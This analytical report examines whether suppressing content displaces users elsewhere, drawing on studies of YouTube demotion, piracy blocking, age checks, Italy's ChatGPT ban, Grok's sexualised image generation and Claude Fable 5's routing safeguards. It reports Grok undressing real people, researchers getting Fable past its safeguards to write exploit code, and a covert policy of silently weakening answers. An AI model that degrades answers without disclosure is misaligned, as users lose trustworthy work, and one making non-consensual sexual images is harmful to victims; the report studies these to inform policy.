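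Researchers can't rebuild Faddoul and colleagues' list for another period, because it depended on recording YouTube's recommendations as they appeared. For a new study, they could start from *YouNICon* (2023), a dataset of 596,967 videos from 1,912 channels that had produced conspiracy content, with 3,161 of the videos labelled by hand. Since it selects videos by channel, a drop in recommendations wouldn't automatically remove new videos from the count. Researchers could avoid the ageing problem by comparing how many links each video received in a fixed period, such as its first 30 days, and they could count links to copies on BitChute in the same tweets. They could also compare countries, which Buntain and colleagues couldn't do. In December 2019 YouTube was extending the change to Britain, Ireland, South Africa and several other countries, so sharing in countries that didn't yet have it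 could show what would have happened without it.

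## Do people who are turned away look for another source?

Buntain and colleagues could count links to videos, but they couldn't tell whether people went looking for a video that YouTube had stopped recommending. Whether people do so probably depends on how they had been finding such videos.

The study of 1,181 Americans that Thought Shrapnel described shows in the most detail how people reach these videos. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) asked participants to install a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension recorded what they watched on YouTube, what YouTube recommended to them, and which page they had visited just before each video. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist ones, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as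 unfairly marginalised.

| | Alternative | Extremist | Mainstream news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched at least one video | 15% | 6% | 44% |
| Views by people who subscribed to a channel of that type | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Views that began from a page outside YouTube | 52% | 47% | 42% |

In the study by Chen and colleagues, 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. The study also looked for "rabbit holes", in which someone follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to three per cent of participants and made up one in 10,000 video visits. Three per cent of the site's more than 250 million American users is several million people.

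These figures may undermine the case for demotion less than they seem to. That case assumes that many viewers find the material by accident, but the figures date from after the 2019 change and may cover only the viewing that remained after demotion. Chen and colleagues add that the people most open to this material may have found it before 2019 and subscribed.

The displacement ratio also depends on which views demotion removes, and these may be very different from the views that remain. YouTube could still recommend the demoted videos to a channel's subscribers, so most of the lost views probably came from people who didn't subscribe. So the ratio could be low even if nine in ten of the remaining views were deliberate.

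### Bots that stop choosing for themselves

A person's viewing history reflects both what they wanted and what the site suggested. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts (bots) to separate the two. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of them regular viewers of far-right channels, from Nielsen's browsing records for 2021 and 2022. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the person's history. The other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. One took the top suggestion beside each video, one picked at random from the same list, and one picked at random from the homepage.

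The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After 30 to 40 moderate videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

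So the heaviest viewers wanted more partisan material than YouTube was offering them, which makes them the most likely to look elsewhere if YouTube stopped carrying it. But the experiment can't show what recommendations did before 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored channels by their politics, which is a poor guide to whether a video is harmful. The real people's viewing histories also included recommendations they had accepted, so the gap measures how their choices differed from blindly following YouTube's recommendations, not what they would have watched without any.

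### Hiding pirated films in search results

People who want something may not want it enough to search for long. Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019) tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* The experiment was a test of demotion because people could still reach the pirated copies.

The researchers asked people to choose a film they wanted to see and find it online with a search engine built for the study. Each participant got a $20 prepaid card and could keep whatever they didn't spend. One group saw ordinary search results. For a second group, the researchers replaced all the pirate links on the first page with legal ones and put legal links at the top of each later page, but left other pirate links further down. For a third group, they did the reverse and promoted pirate links.

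In the first experiment, which 196 people finished, 20 per cent of those who saw ordinary results chose a pirated copy, compared with six per cent when the researchers demoted pirate links and 43 per cent when they promoted them. A second experiment, with 234 people of student age, added a milder demotion that changed only the first three results. Piracy fell from 38 per cent to 24 per cent with the milder demotion and to eight per cent with the full one, though the effect of the milder demotion was only weakly significant.

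The most relevant participants are those whose first search showed that they wanted a pirated copy. In the first experiment, they made about four searches each when the pirate links were hard to find, compared with 2.5 when they saw ordinary results. Even so, across both experiments, 25 of the 31 who saw the full demotion bought the film legally, compared with only four of the 25 who saw ordinary results.

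These groups are tiny, and the money participants received made paying easier, although a further experiment that paid people only $1.50 gave similar results. Sivan and colleagues also put legal links where the pirate links had been, so the experiment can't show what people would have done if the pirate links had only been ranked lower. A legal copy of a film is as good to watch as a pirated one, but working ransomware has no lawful equivalent, so someone who asks an AI model for it has less reason to settle for what the model offers instead.

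### Blocking one pirate site or many

Britain's courts provided a larger test by ordering six internet providers, which covered 98 per cent of the market, to block pirate sites. In May 2012 they blocked the Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. A block is stronger than demotion because the usual route to the site stops working. But the pirated files stayed online, and people could reach them through other sites or with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

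Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used a tracking company's records of which sites people visited in the seven months around each wave of blocking. Everybody faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had barely used them. Any change caused by the blocks should have been largest among the heavy users.

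The table shows how much a person's visits changed after the block for each extra monthly visit they had made to the blocked sites before it. Torrent sites help people copy files from one another's computers, while cyberlockers store files on their own servers.

| Visits to | One site blocked, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 53 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other torrent sites | +0.22%* | +0.69% | −1.25%* (with cyberlockers) |
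| Cyberlockers | +0.08% | −1.41%* | (included above) |
| VPN sites | +1.06%* | +4.54%* | +1.00% |
| Paid legal sites | +0.14% | +1.34%* | +1.04%* |

An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the five per cent level. After the Pirate Bay block, its users went to other torrent sites and VPNs, and their use of legal services did not rise for long. After the later blocks, users of the blocked sites increased their visits to legal services by eight per cent in 2013 and by between seven and 12 per cent in 2014. They also visited some of the pirate sites that were still open less often, which is a spillover benefit. (The 2014 figure for those sites is probably too large, because heavy users' visits had already been falling faster than other people's.)

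Danaher and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference. Blocking many sites could frighten people by suggesting that the authorities were serious, or it could make piracy more trouble, because people would have to find and learn to use unfamiliar sites. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, but in 2013 visits fell only at cyberlockers, and several of the blocked sites had been directories of links to them. The researchers therefore favour the second explanation.

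Some of the difference between the waves may be due to better legal services rather than the number of sites blocked. Netflix opened in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost access to the Pirate Bay that May had fewer well-known legal services to turn to than people who lost access to other sites in 2013 or 2014.

Even the 2012 block of the Pirate Bay may have pushed less piracy to other sites than it first appears. The site's heaviest users cut their visits to it from 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Other torrent sites therefore gained about one visit for every ten the Pirate Bay lost, a displacement ratio of about 0.1. The ratio is nearer 0.2 if these users' visits to all torrent sites would otherwise have fallen by 19 per cent, as the researchers' equation implies for people who didn't use the Pirate Bay. But someone can download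 several films in one visit, and a list of known sites can miss new copies of a blocked one, so the true ratio could be much higher.

Shutting down a site that stores pirated files seems to work better than cutting off a route to them. In the earlier research that Danaher and colleagues review, digital film revenues rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent after the American authorities shut down the file-hosting site Megaupload. After the closure of Kino.to, a German site that only linked to pirated films, people pirated more on other sites and new link sites appeared.

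Both this study and the search experiment came from a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives gifts from the American film industry. Danaher told the news site TorrentFreak (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*) that the centre guarantees researchers the right to publish their results regardless of what the studios think of them.

### Age checks on one site but not its rival

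In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial amount of pornography to use government identification or a commercial service to check that visitors were adults. Over 20 other states have since passed similar laws. The largest pornography site in the United States complied, but its biggest rival did not.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) studied how Google searches changed after states passed age-verification laws. They published their plan before the analysis, and compared states that had passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other states where searches had followed a similar trend before the law. They reported the final figures in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026). Three months after the laws passed, searches for the site that complied were 51 per cent lower than expected,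 searches for its rival were 48.1 per cent higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6 per cent higher.

The first two percentages are shares of different totals, so their similarity doesn't show that displacement was almost complete. If both sites had started with the same number of searches, the ratio of searches gained to searches lost would be 0.94. If the site that complied had started with twice as many, it would be 0.47. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell. They measured searches rather than visits, but the two had risen and fallen together in the past.

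An age check is a much stronger measure than demotion because it blocks visitors until they identify themselves. Visitors also can't miss it, and in this case the best-known alternative had no such check. Many of the people who moved were probably adults who didn't want to hand over identification. The laws are meant to protect children, but searches don't reveal anyone's age, so even a ratio of 0.94 would not show how many children went to the other site. AI companies face the same difficulty when they verify users, since some of the people who leave may have had harmless plans and not wanted to go through verification.

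### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The closest thing to a test with an AI service came on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. This, too, was far stronger than demotion, and it was broader than a refusal because it blocked every use of ChatGPT, most of them harmless.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with the rest of the European Union. On the first working day after the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52.2 points higher than expected. Google scales these figures to the busiest day in the period, so they don't measure the share of people who searched. The effect then faded, averaging 20.6 points over the week. About nine per cent more people used Tor bridges that week, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations. Use of Tor's ordinary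 entry points barely changed.

The researchers also followed over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where people store and publish software. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about half as likely to release a new version of a program on the first two working days of the ban. After that, there was no significant difference. Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers lost time looking for a way around the ban and then found one.

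That fits the searches, but some programmers may instead have switched to another tool or gone back to working without one. Releases are also rare (about one programmer in 40 makes one on a given day), and the broader measures of output did not change significantly. The study didn't measure visits to rival chatbots or how many people gave up on ChatGPT, so it doesn't give a displacement ratio.

An Italian who used a VPN also returned to the same model on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could still supervise them. Someone whom OpenAI itself refuses can't get around the refusal by using a VPN to appear to be in another country.

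### When an AI service removes a kind of output

Two AI companies have withdrawn something many of their users wanted, but nobody seems to have measured where those users went. In February 2023, Luka stopped its companion chatbot, Replika, from engaging in erotic roleplay. After an outcry, it restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before February. In 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, stopped hosting models made to depict real people.

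Replika and Civitai users may have behaved differently. Some Replika users had spent months with one companion, and another chatbot would not have been the same to them, even one with fewer restrictions. A person who wants fake pictures of a celebrity probably has no such loyalty to Civitai. Models that people had already downloaded would also have kept working.

Better numbers exist for the forums where people share and request sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sexual deepfake sites, closed after losing a company it depended on. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure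 as one event and studied three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They named only 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two.

Each site's synthetic control combines that site's sections for other kinds of pornography. The table shows the average weekly difference between the observed values and those the control predicted.

| Section | Posts per week | New contributors per week |
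|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | unknown |
| Site A, deepfakes | +737* | +111* |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103* | +11* |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | no reliable estimate |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | no reliable estimate |

An asterisk again marks significance at the five per cent level. The 4chan result was the most extreme among the ten sections compared, but ten sections are too few for any result to reach that level. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section, 86 per cent asked for sexual deepfakes, often of the poster's girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

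Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved the activity around without reducing it. Their figures better support the claim that activity didn't fall than the claim that it moved. Earlier researchers had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The increase on Site A alone was more than five times that. Even if MrDeepfakes had become much busier by the end, its contributors could hardly account for most of the rise. Some of the new posters may have been people who had only watched before, but something else was probably attracting people too.

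Better image generators are one possible explanation. They would increase the number of deepfakes without affecting the other kinds of pornography in the comparison, so the synthetic control would not account for them. News coverage of the law could also have made people curious. The timing also makes the rise harder to attribute to the law. Activity on Site A began to rise in mid-March, before the vote and around the date of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days until just before the vote. On Site B, users label their own posts, and some may have stopped using "celebrities" once it looked risky.

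Closing a site and threatening its users with prosecution is much harsher than demotion, yet activity on these three sites did not fall. Users may have thought prosecution unlikely, though, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three was removing images. They also looked only at places where people share deepfakes, so their data would not include anyone who stopped making them when MrDeepfakes closed.

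### Why some people look and others don't

Splitting the displacement ratio into three parts makes these cases easier to compare. Let n be the share of lost uses where the person notices that something is missing, s the share of those where they look for it, and f the share of searches that end in a good enough substitute. The ratio is then n × s × f, provided each successful search replaces one lost use.

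Suppose one in ten people notice that a site has demoted a video, half of those look for it, and nine in ten who look find it. Then 4.5% of people still find the video (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9). If a chatbot refuses a request, everyone notices, so with the same rates of looking and finding, the share is 45%, ten times as high. Studies of blocks and bans therefore probably overstate how much demotion would displace, but they may be a fairer guide to refusals.

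The strength of demand mainly affects s, and it varies considerably among people who want harmful content. In the search experiment, most people trying to pirate a film gave up after a few extra searches. The deepfake forums suggest more persistence, but their members had already gone to some trouble to find them, so we can infer little from them about people who would make such an image only if it were easy. There seem to be many such people. According to Fontana and colleagues, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks of X adding image editing to it, which made a separate tool unnecessary.

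The substitutes determine f, but they also affect s, because people are more willing to search when they expect to succeed. Someone who has lost access to the Pirate Bay but already knows another torrent site hardly has to search at all. Many people already have a second chatbot on their phone, so if only one company's model refuses a request, they can try another in a few seconds, and both s and f will be high. If all the well-known models refuse, the user has to find an unfamiliar tool, learn to use it and decide whether to trust it, as pirates did after the later British blocks.

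A harmless alternative can also lower s. The pirates who gave up could get a legal copy of the same film, and people who lost their pirate sites in 2013 and 2014 could subscribe to Netflix. This might work for some AI requests. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get into an ex-partner's phone because they are worried about their child may accept help with contacting a lawyer, but someone who wants to read the ex-partner's messages probably won't.

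## What happens when the developer leaves another interface open?

Sometimes the nearest substitute for a suppressed output comes from the same company. In January 2026 the social network X restricted what its chatbot, Grok, would do to pictures of real people, but Grok's own website and app went on producing more explicit images than the version on X. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which passes certain requests to a weaker Anthropic model. This also leaves a second route open, but one that can do less than Fable 5 itself.

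### Grok in January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X, where Grok has its own account. Anyone could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result publicly. X added this feature in December 2025, and on 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that the account posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. In many cases, users had asked Grok to undress women or children.

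Estimates of how many of the images were sexualised depend on the definition and the dates:

| Estimate | Period | Images counted | Images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 273,000 |
| Genevieve Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 161,000 |

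Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Oh counted about 6,700 such images an hour. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, judged 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images to be sexualised and scaled this up to about three million. That total includes an estimated 23,000-plus images of children, based on 101 in the sample. The centre's definition includes anyone shown in underwear or swimwear, whether or not they had agreed, so three million is not a count of images made without consent.

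X first responded on 9 January (8 January in the United States) by letting only paying subscribers make images through the Grok account. Free users could still alter pictures with an edit button on X, or use Grok's app and website. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing for any user. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked such edits of photographs worldwide but blocked newly generated images of real people only where they are illegal.

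Neither step covered Grok's app or website. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, reported that on 20 January Grok could still make sexualised images of people.

### The fall on X

AI Forensics seems to have made the only count that covers the periods both before and after the restrictions. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of 20,000 images the Grok account made between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below ten per cent. Verified users, most of whom pay for X, made 22 per cent of the account's images before the paywall and almost all of them afterwards.

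If verified users kept making as many images as before, the paywall reduced the total by 78 per cent. Since the share of images showing minimal clothing also fell, the number of such images would then have fallen by roughly 96 per cent (0.22 × 10 / 53 ≈ 0.04). The fall would be smaller if many free users subscribed to keep making images.

The share had already fallen by the day X announced its ban on revealing images, so X had probably introduced a filter before announcing it. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since requests had risen fourteenfold within days and such a sudden craze can also fade quickly. Users also had reasons to be nervous, because France opened an investigation on 2 January and Musk warned the next day that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences.

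To calculate a displacement ratio, researchers would also need to know how many more of these images were made on Grok's app and website, which only xAI can see. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, apparently from outside X, and most contained nudity or sexual activity. But Grok's website had offered a "spicy" mode for adult content since August 2025, so many people were probably already using it to make such content. Without an earlier sample, researchers can't tell how many arrived in January. If 96 per cent of 200,000 images a day disappeared from X, even a displacement ratio of 0.05 would mean about 9,600 more a day elsewhere.

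### What remained in February and March

The restrictions did not end the abuse on X. Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images could still be retrieved for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

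On most days the share was in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above six per cent, so a single burst of activity can't explain the result.

This three per cent and AI Forensics' 53 per cent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the abuse fell by over 90 per cent. AI Forensics counted every image of a scantily dressed person, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which someone explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparable data from before the restrictions and no view of private use. The share on X could be three per cent whether the people who stopped using Grok there had given up or had all moved to its website. The study shows that the abuse persisted, but it can't show how much of it moved.

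Some of the abuse may have changed form without leaving X. Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, which X had specifically mentioned, but still produced images of women in other close-fitting clothes. Only 5.2 per cent of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved a change into swimwear. A narrow rule can push people towards whatever it doesn't cover, but we would need an earlier count to show that this happened here too.

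A small group made most of the requests. Of the 839 users in the confirmed cases, 170 were responsible for more than one, and together they accounted for 56 per cent of the total. The nine most active accounted for 20 per cent. So at least some determined users had stayed on X, although Grok's website offered more explicit images. They made their requests in public, probably as paying customers, and X could have closed their accounts.

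### Is an image less harmful if nobody posts it?

Total harm may have fallen even if many people moved to Grok's website, because an image made there stays private unless somebody shares it. On X, 95 per cent of the posts that called on Grok were replies to other people's posts, so an altered picture could appear directly below the victim's own photograph, where both the victim and their followers would see it.

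Public images also encouraged imitation. People could already edit pictures with Grok before 31 December, so the sudden jump after a post by the site's owner suggests that many users were copying what they had seen. Some of the increase was probably ordinary interest in a new feature. Stopping Grok from posting these images could therefore reduce requests from people who would not otherwise have thought of making one, including some who might have gone on to use other tools. Defenders of demotion expect the same kind of spillover benefit from YouTube.

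However, AI Forensics describes the images and videos from Grok's separate service as vastly more explicit than those on X, with full nudity and sexual acts. The people who make them can also post them later or use them for blackmail. Suppose a restriction prevents 100 public images that each do one unit of harm, but people make 20 private ones instead. If they use five of these against the victims, doing ten units of harm each, and the other 15 stay private and do 0.2 units each, total harm falls from 100 units to 53. If they use ten this way, total harm rises to 102. AI Forensics considers even the images that stay private harmful, and argues that the law should punish people for making them.

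Activity that moves to the website also escapes outside scrutiny. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce the risks that Grok creates on the platform, but in January it did not cover Grok's own website and apps. AI Forensics warns that this allows "regulatory arbitrage", since X can come under pressure while the same company offers the capability elsewhere. Researchers also can't sample private images the way Fontana and colleagues sampled public ones.

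Yet xAI could still supervise these users, because it runs the website too. That makes a developer's own second interface a better place for users to end up than an uncensored model on somebody's computer, but only if the developer acts on what it can see. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images from Grok's separate image tool that seemed to show minors, and reported them to the French authorities.

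xAI could have applied the same limits to every interface. That would have ended the public posting without leaving a more explicit generator open, although some users would then have looked for another company's tool. Most of the big chatbots would probably have refused them. In tests by the magazine Wired, described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the requests, while Google's Gemini rejected one and fulfilled another. Websites that specialise in undressing people would have been more willing, and Fontana and colleagues cite a study of 20 popular ones. So limits on every interface might have moved the most persistent users to less accountable companies, but they would have done more to stop people who only wanted to try what they had seen on X.

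### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests on restricted subjects. When it launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic routed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. It also rerouted suspected attempts at distillation, which could otherwise have produced substitute models outside its control. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request was rerouted and expected this to affect fewer than five per cent of sessions.

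The result depends on the interface. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's apps automatically switch from Fable to Opus and name the model that answered. In the main API, Fable blocks the request and returns a reason, and outside developers can choose to have Opus answer instead.

Passing a request to a weaker model should cause less displacement than refusing it, because many people will get an answer that is good enough. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical computing tasks, the safeguards interrupted 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts, and Opus 4.8 completed them. Fable still scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. That small difference gave people with harmless tasks like these little reason to go elsewhere.

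Someone with bad intentions also gets whatever help Opus gives, so the safeguard withholds only what Fable can do beyond Opus. A person who leaves needs a tool that is better than Opus at that task, and fewer tools meet that standard than could replace a model that simply refused. On Grok, by contrast, people who wanted explicit images could get results that suited them better by moving to the website.

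An episode soon after the launch showed that a safeguard achieves little when the weaker model can do the same job. Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July.

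Anthropic then tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Blocking that task in Fable should therefore barely reduce harm, since even the model that takes over can do it.

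Anthropic still blocked this easily replaced task, using a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It argues that a wide safety margin protects more dangerous capabilities, because someone who gets past the edge of that margin has usually reached only routine work. That may be a good reason to block the task, but doing so gives people who need help with such work more reason to use another service.

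Anthropic changed the safeguards several times in the first two months:

| Date in 2026 | Requests affected | What happened to them | Was the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Sent to Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| 9 June | Frontier AI development | Fable gave a weakened answer | No |
| 11 June | Frontier AI development | Sent to Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| 1 July | Cybersecurity | New classifier sent more requests to Opus 4.8 | Yes |
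| 7 August | Biology | About 85 per cent fewer sent away, the rest to Opus 5 | Yes |

The August change suggests that most of the biology requests Fable had been redirecting were harmless, at least by Anthropic's later standards. A displacement ratio based on all these requests would mostly have measured where students, patients and doctors went. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5 and is not yet usable for professional biology research. Researchers in these fields may have the strongest legitimate reason to look elsewhere, and Anthropic hopes to serve them by giving verified users access.

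### Hidden and visible suppression

Anthropic had concealed one restriction at launch. It worried that Fable would help other companies build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, so it limited the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large models. In a blog post of 10 June, Willison (2026) quoted the original *System Card*, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic's methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran, and using a light form of fine-tuning. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

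*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company later explained why it had hidden the restriction. When users can see that a safeguard has blocked a request, they can keep rewording it until it succeeds. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Because a hidden one gives users less feedback, Anthropic could target it more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

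Hiding a restriction should also reduce displacement, but only until the people affected notice it. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic's estimates imply that Fable would have weakened its responses to at least three in ten of their requests, often enough for a careful team to notice. Heavier users would have seen a smaller share. Early prototypes also caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, though Anthropic didn't release those versions.

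Anthropic had announced the rule but concealed each use of it, which can drive away people the rule never affects. Suppose Fable weakens its answers to 30 of every 100,000 requests. The people who sent those 30 may not notice, but everyone who knows about the rule can wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. If that doubt moves one per cent of the other requests to a competitor, Anthropic loses about 1,000 harmless requests in order to weaken 30 answers.

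Nobody has published figures on how many people left, but the reaction was hostile. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. These critics had professional reasons to object, but their complaints show how one hidden restriction can make people suspicious of a company's other safeguards, especially when the restriction also holds back its competitors.

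Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days. Fable now openly sends these requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The suspension on 12 June followed so quickly that usage figures would be hard to use to distinguish the effect of the hidden restriction from the effect of losing the model.

Hidden suppression also works much better for some outputs than for others. Someone who asks Grok to undress a person can see at once whether it did, so xAI could hardly conceal a refusal. An engineer who asks for advice on complex software may need weeks to discover that the advice was poor. A developer can most easily hide a weakened answer from people who can't judge it, and if the classifier flags a legitimate request by mistake, those people may waste a lot of work.

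## How good a substitute are open-weight models?

If Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can also try an open-weight model. How well that model replaces Fable 5 depends on what it can do, whether it complies, what it costs and how easy it is to use. The strongest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer, so people who want to avoid supervision often have to use a much weaker one.

### How many months behind

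Researchers usually measure the capability gap in months. They take an open-weight model's test score and work out how much earlier a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, reached the same score.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI names GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, as the most capable open-weight model at the time. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, though AISI gives these tests less weight because it has fewer of them. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

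The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested the same model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Two other estimates cover more models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's findings, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates the gap as of 3 December.

| Estimate | Type of test | Open-weight model | Months behind |
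|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average since January | 4 |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, July | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

It would be easy to conclude from Epoch AI's figures that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other things, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look better than it is. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 12 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, it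 was 19 points behind. (The private test was also harder, which may have spread the scores out.)

How far open-weight models lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on it. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out.

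Even with a gap of three months, people may also have to wait longer than that to download today's best capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 on the same index by December, and nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to match it. AISI gives a similar warning about its own estimate. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

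Testers also have to decide whether to switch off the closed models' safeguards. CAISI had the monitors and filters around the models disabled for its capability tests, to see the most the models could do. Moonshot left the safeguards on when it compared its earlier Kimi K3 with Fable 5. Kimi K3 scored 42 on a set of very long programming tasks and Fable 5 scored 35, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that Fable's safeguards intervened on 35 per cent of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

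Moonshot's comparison is a less fair measure of Fable's underlying ability, but it is closer to what users get. For requests that Fable passes to Opus 4.8, the gap is smaller than CAISI's method would suggest.

### What a gap of a few months means in practice

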